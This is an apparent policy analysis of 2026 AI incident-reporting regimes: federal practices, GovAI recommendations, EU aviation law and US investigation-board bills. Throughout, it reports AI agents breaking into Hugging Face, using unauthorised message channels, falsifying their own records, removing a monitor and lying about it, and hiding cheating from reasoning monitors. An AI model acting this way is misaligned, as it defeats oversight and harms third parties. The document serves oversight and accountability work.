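NIST, NSA and CISA published the most detailed federal document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. NIST is the government's standards institute and CISA is its civilian cybersecurity agency. The document sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

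It defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from the AI system. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment, a message to a stranger or the misuse of physical machinery, and it does not have to affect anyone outside the company.

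For learning from incidents, this definition is much better than California's, which requires death, injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception. Claude's visa applications and the attack by Tarn's agent on the flower grower would probably qualify. OpenAI's service outage of early July 2026 might at least have been a near-miss, since agents were using the service to exchange messages without permission.

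The definition still leaves room for judgment about what is "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores in advance, and list common scores as future work. A company could therefore build a scale on which most of its own incidents look minor.

The definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, because they count as instructed. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to this in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He also complains that the practices address only the organisations that run agents, although about half of the incidents he reviewed reached somebody else. Investigators need to know whether an attacker misled the agent or it acted unprompted, even though the difference matters little to a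 victim. The first case calls for better resistance to attackers, and the second for different training or tighter limits. A reporting rule could cover both cases and record which one occurred.

### Preserve, repair, then restart

The practices on response begin with evidence. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists what a company should preserve, as far as the investigation needs it: the model's weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, network logs, and the actions that safeguards blocked. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant, and complete enough to reconstruct each agent's actions and written reasoning. Humans should verify the key facts, and any AI models that help should come from a different family from the one under investigation. In August, METR and Redwood relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

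The company should also shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones and check them for the same failure. Hoefer reports that the guidance calls for a root cause analysis and an after-action report.

Before agents resume work, the company should:

- rebuild the system from versions it has verified
- fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited
- confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work
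- check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions against them
- record who decided to restart and what risk they accepted

According to a UN scientific panel's findings, summarised in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's agents set up a new message board within days of the July restart. A company following the October practices would have kept the messages that OpenAI erased. By replaying what the agents had done, it might also have noticed that its repair left them free to do the same again.

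If an incident happens during training, the company should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour involved nor makes it harder to detect, a practice with no close equivalent in older industries. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop mentioning it.

None of the ten practices is about revising the company's safety framework. An after-action report could lead to a revision, but a company could also write the report, repair its test environment and restart with the same framework.

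### Voluntary, with some legal weight

The ten practices are voluntary for companies. They refer to existing reporting duties under other laws and recommend that companies also voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

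Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether an AI company has acted reasonably. If they are right, the benchmark would put pressure on a company only after someone sued. A company that had destroyed its logs after an incident could then have trouble explaining itself in court, even though no statute required it to keep them.

On 2 November NIST published a report on a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its main incident guide, possibly in two parts. One would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and the other misuse, malfunctions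 and unintended actions.

OpenAI had started its own disclosure scheme in September. It published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, the earliest from October 2025, and promised more. The company called the reports an initial set, not a full account. The Standard also notes in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* that OpenAI had acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them.

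### A federal investigator

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate serious AI incidents. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Developers would have to preserve records, as airlines have to preserve wreckage. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes Arnold and Llerena's article in *The Guardian* at length.

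The proposal also limits the investigator, which could open a case only after a clear trigger and would have to investigate only that incident. The law could protect certain confidential information. A single agency would have priority, so that a company would not face several inquiries into the same facts.

Limiting an investigation to the incident reassures companies, but the limit has to be broad. If it were too narrow, an investigator could not study the model's training or look for a wider pattern, which OpenAI's terms also ruled out for METR and Redwood.

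Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a narrower review of individual decisions. They want companies to record a named person for every consequential decision, and any challenge to it, before acting on it. A serious outcome, or a credible sign that the process had failed, would trigger a public review of that decision. The reviewers would ask whether the company had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, and would not condemn a reasonable decision because it turned out badly. In OpenAI's case, they might have asked who approved the restart of 7 July and what that person knew. The scheme depends on the records existing, and its first step, publication by the laboratories, is voluntary.

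### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September 2026. Its author, Zaheed Kara, starts from the fact that the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, victims, government testers and the companies themselves, not through the reporting laws. Most of the brief's seven recommendations address something that went wrong in the cases already described.

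| Recommendation | A gap it would address |
|---|---|
| Include near misses in mandatory reporting | The EU code sets no reporting deadline for them |
| Include incidents in training, testing and internal use | OpenAI had not released the main model in the July attack |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine |
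| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI erased the agents' messages during a repair |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | A frank report can become evidence against the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | California requires neither a root cause analysis nor a repair plan |

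The last recommendation matters most for safety frameworks, because a company that must submit a plan to fix a failure, and knows that somebody will check, has to decide whether the failure lay in one badly configured server or in its rules. BP's failure to follow up its own 2019 investigation at Toledo is a warning against investigating without checking that the problems are fixed.

Mandatory reporting of near misses would produce far more reports than any of today's schemes. A developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests could have many small control failures a week. Aviation partly avoids the problem by listing events that people can recognise without assessing risk. An AI list might include any contact with the live internet during a test that was supposed to have no access to it, or any change an agent makes to its own monitoring.

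### The European alternative

The EU's own aviation law already contains the main principles, so the EU would not have to borrow the American model. Regulation 996/2010 requires every member state to have a permanent accident investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulators. It restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, though a court or other competent authority can allow disclosure if the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to state what they have done or intend to do, and must give reasons if they intend to do nothing.

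A second law, Regulation 376/2014, covers less serious events. Pilots, engineers and others must report listed hazards within 72 hours, and employers may not punish them for what they report unless it involves deliberate wrongdoing or grossly irresponsible conduct.

Applying these principles to the AI Act would take the investigation of serious incidents away from the AI Office, which supervises the companies and may itself have missed a warning. One body for the whole EU would make more sense than 27 national ones because the code covers so few developers. The protection for employees might be easier to adopt. A legal duty to report hazards, with protection for those who report them, could have brought the warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May to the attention of people who would act on them.

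The argument against a separate European body is that the AI Office already lacks staff, and a second organisation would compete for the same specialists. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92, which provides some of the benefit of a separate body without new legislation. But their work would not naturally include assessing the Commission's own supervision.

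### The bills in Congress

Two bills would create investigation boards. One of them, Senator Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, would set up an independent board without regulatory powers. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board would have subpoena power, publish its findings and recommendations, and also examine failures of government oversight. A voluntary, anonymised system would collect reports of near misses.

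The ROOT CAUSE Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House on 18 November, would place a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. The board would have no power to regulate or enforce, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would need a majority vote of its members to open an investigation.

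CISA could support a new board with staff and technical help from the start. But CISA has helped to write the government's AI incident guidance, and a board inside it might have to decide whether that guidance was wrong. Markey's board would be better protected, at least on paper. Both bills are written around cyber incidents, and neither would clearly cover an AI agent that sent false evidence to the police or misused laboratory equipment.

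The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws.

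The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

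None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026, and any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and many have promised to investigate technology companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) point out in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what Democrats will do about AI. President Trump could also veto a bill he dislikes.

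### Which incidents would count

The choice of trigger determines whether a review board or reporting law would have had any incidents to handle in 2026. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for their bill, but it defines a covered incident as one that occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems that a company offers to others. During the breach, OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and the main model was unreleased.

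| Rule | Would the Hugging Face breach count? | Would Claude's visa applications count? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials | Almost certainly not, as nobody was hurt |
| EU code | Disputed, though OpenAI did notify the EU | Probably not as a serious incident |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Probably not, because it began in a test | Probably not, for the same reason |
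| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Yes | Probably |

The only definition that covers both cases is voluntary. Excluding tests makes some sense, because a company that deliberately provokes bad behaviour in a sealed environment should not have to report every success. A better exemption would apply only if the agent stayed inside the test, because once it reaches somebody else's system, it matters little to the victim that the developer was only testing.

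A board can set a low threshold for reports and a higher one for investigations. A TechRadar contributor counted roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents that the four largest developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and puts the true number at more than 80. A five-member board could not investigate each of these in depth, but it could read short reports on all of them, as NASA does for pilots, and choose a few to investigate. That choice would be less drastic if investigations came in different sizes, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's three.

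Requiring a majority vote to open a review guards against frivolous cases, but a divided board might never take up an embarrassing one. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the board to review some cases, such as any in which an AI agent gains access to a third party's systems and its developer learns of it from the victim.

### Candour and liability

A useful incident report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is the same information a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia fears that companies will hide weaknesses if they expect a report to automatically trigger punishment or an unwarranted shutdown (quoted in Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

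The National Law Review article notes that the October practices do not address legal privilege, and it advises companies to conduct investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, to keep them protected. This is sound advice for a client, but if every company follows it, outsiders may be unable to read the most informative after-action reports.

The government has made the problem harder for itself, because Clayton wants it to have a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies while also being the "cop on the beat". Near-miss reporting in American aviation worked only after NASA took it over from the FAA. NIST could play a similar role for AI, since it cannot punish anyone and companies can already report to it voluntarily under the practices. But it would take a statute, rather than voluntary guidance, to waive a fine or block a lawsuit.

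Aviation law bars courts from using the NTSB's conclusions in damages suits but lets them use the underlying facts. A safe harbour for AI could likewise protect an early report while still letting courts use the logs. It should not cover companies that conceal an incident or report it only after a journalist asks about it. Without such conditions, a safe harbour would mostly reward companies for reporting harm they had already caused.

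The record of 2026 does not suggest that companies are candid when left alone, either. OpenAI decided not to disclose its agents' use of a German wiki because it did not consider the episode a security incident, and acknowledged it after Reuters reported it. No law would have punished that disclosure. Fear of punishment is therefore only one reason companies stay silent, and protection from liability will not remove the others, such as embarrassment and a narrow view of what counts as an incident.

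### Trade secrets and state secrets

An investigator would need to see material that competitors and foreign governments would pay for, such as a model's weights, its training methods and unrepaired flaws in other companies' software. A government office holding this material would also be an attractive target for hackers.

Most of the sensitive information would not have to leave the company. Like METR and Redwood, an investigation board could work on the premises and write both a private and a public report, but the board, not the company, would have the final say on what to remove from the public one. The Cyber Safety Review Board published a detailed account of Chinese espionage against American officials, so even a case that involves intelligence agencies can produce a useful public report.

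State secrets are harder to handle when the government is the customer. If an agent misbehaved on a classified military network, officials could have both a good and a bad reason for secrecy, and the public could not tell them apart. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that classification may hide a record's contents but never its existence. If this rule applied to investigations, Congress could at least count the secret cases and ask about them.

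### Too few experts

Few people can work out what happened from the records of a thousand AI agents, and the companies under investigation can pay them far more than a government agency could. A review board without such people would depend on the company under investigation to explain the company's own evidence.

A review board could borrow some of the specialists it needs. The BRIDGE AI Act, introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a pilot programme at CISA to recruit specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Arnold and Llerena propose letting a federal investigator work with groups like METR. METR's staff would then have legal powers behind them and would no longer need to worry that they might not be invited back after a critical report. The NTSB similarly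 relies on the manufacturer's own engineers but keeps them out of the analysis.

Part-time members with other jobs bring conflicts of interest, as the Cyber Safety Review Board found, and their other work limited how many cases it could take. A small permanent staff with a list of outside specialists would cost more but would retain what it learned from each case. The shortage of experts is a reason to start with a few investigations a year, but it hardly justifies letting the company choose the investigator, since the company draws on the same small group.

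### Evidence that disappears or will not repeat itself

Aircraft investigators can examine the same piece of metal many times, but an AI developer may have changed the model, rebuilt the test environment and deleted the logs before anyone realises there is something to investigate. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had also practised falsifying their own records.

Restarting the same model does not always reproduce its earlier behaviour, because its outputs are partly random. If a model breaks out in 1 of every 1,000 runs, investigators who repeat the test 100 times have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it happen (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095), so 100 runs without a breakout are weak evidence that the model will not break out. Investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a breakout.

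Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) describes a related problem. When attackers tamper with a model, the only sign may be a slight shift in its answers, with no entry in any log. The article covers attacks on models rather than agents acting on their own, but investigators have to reason about probabilities in both cases.

AI investigators can still learn a lot by restarting a preserved model partway through the original run, changing one thing at a time and counting the results, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the exact model and its environment have been kept, they may get better evidence about causes than aviation investigators, who cannot repeat a crash several hundred times to see which factors matter.

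Legislators could require companies to preserve evidence even before a new board exists. They would have to decide how long companies must keep it and how to reconcile that with privacy rules, which often require companies to delete personal data. Storing every intermediate version of every model would be expensive, so the law might require companies to keep ordinary logs for a fixed period and impose the strictest duty only once a company detects an incident or near miss.

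Records outside the developer's control are also useful, because an agent is less likely to have altered them. TechRadar's contributor advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to rely on the logs of the system it entered. Organisations have to keep those logs long enough to investigate incidents they learn about late. OpenAI told Australia about an intrusion into a government system 84 days after it happened, and Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip after 81 days. An organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have already lost the relevant records in either case.
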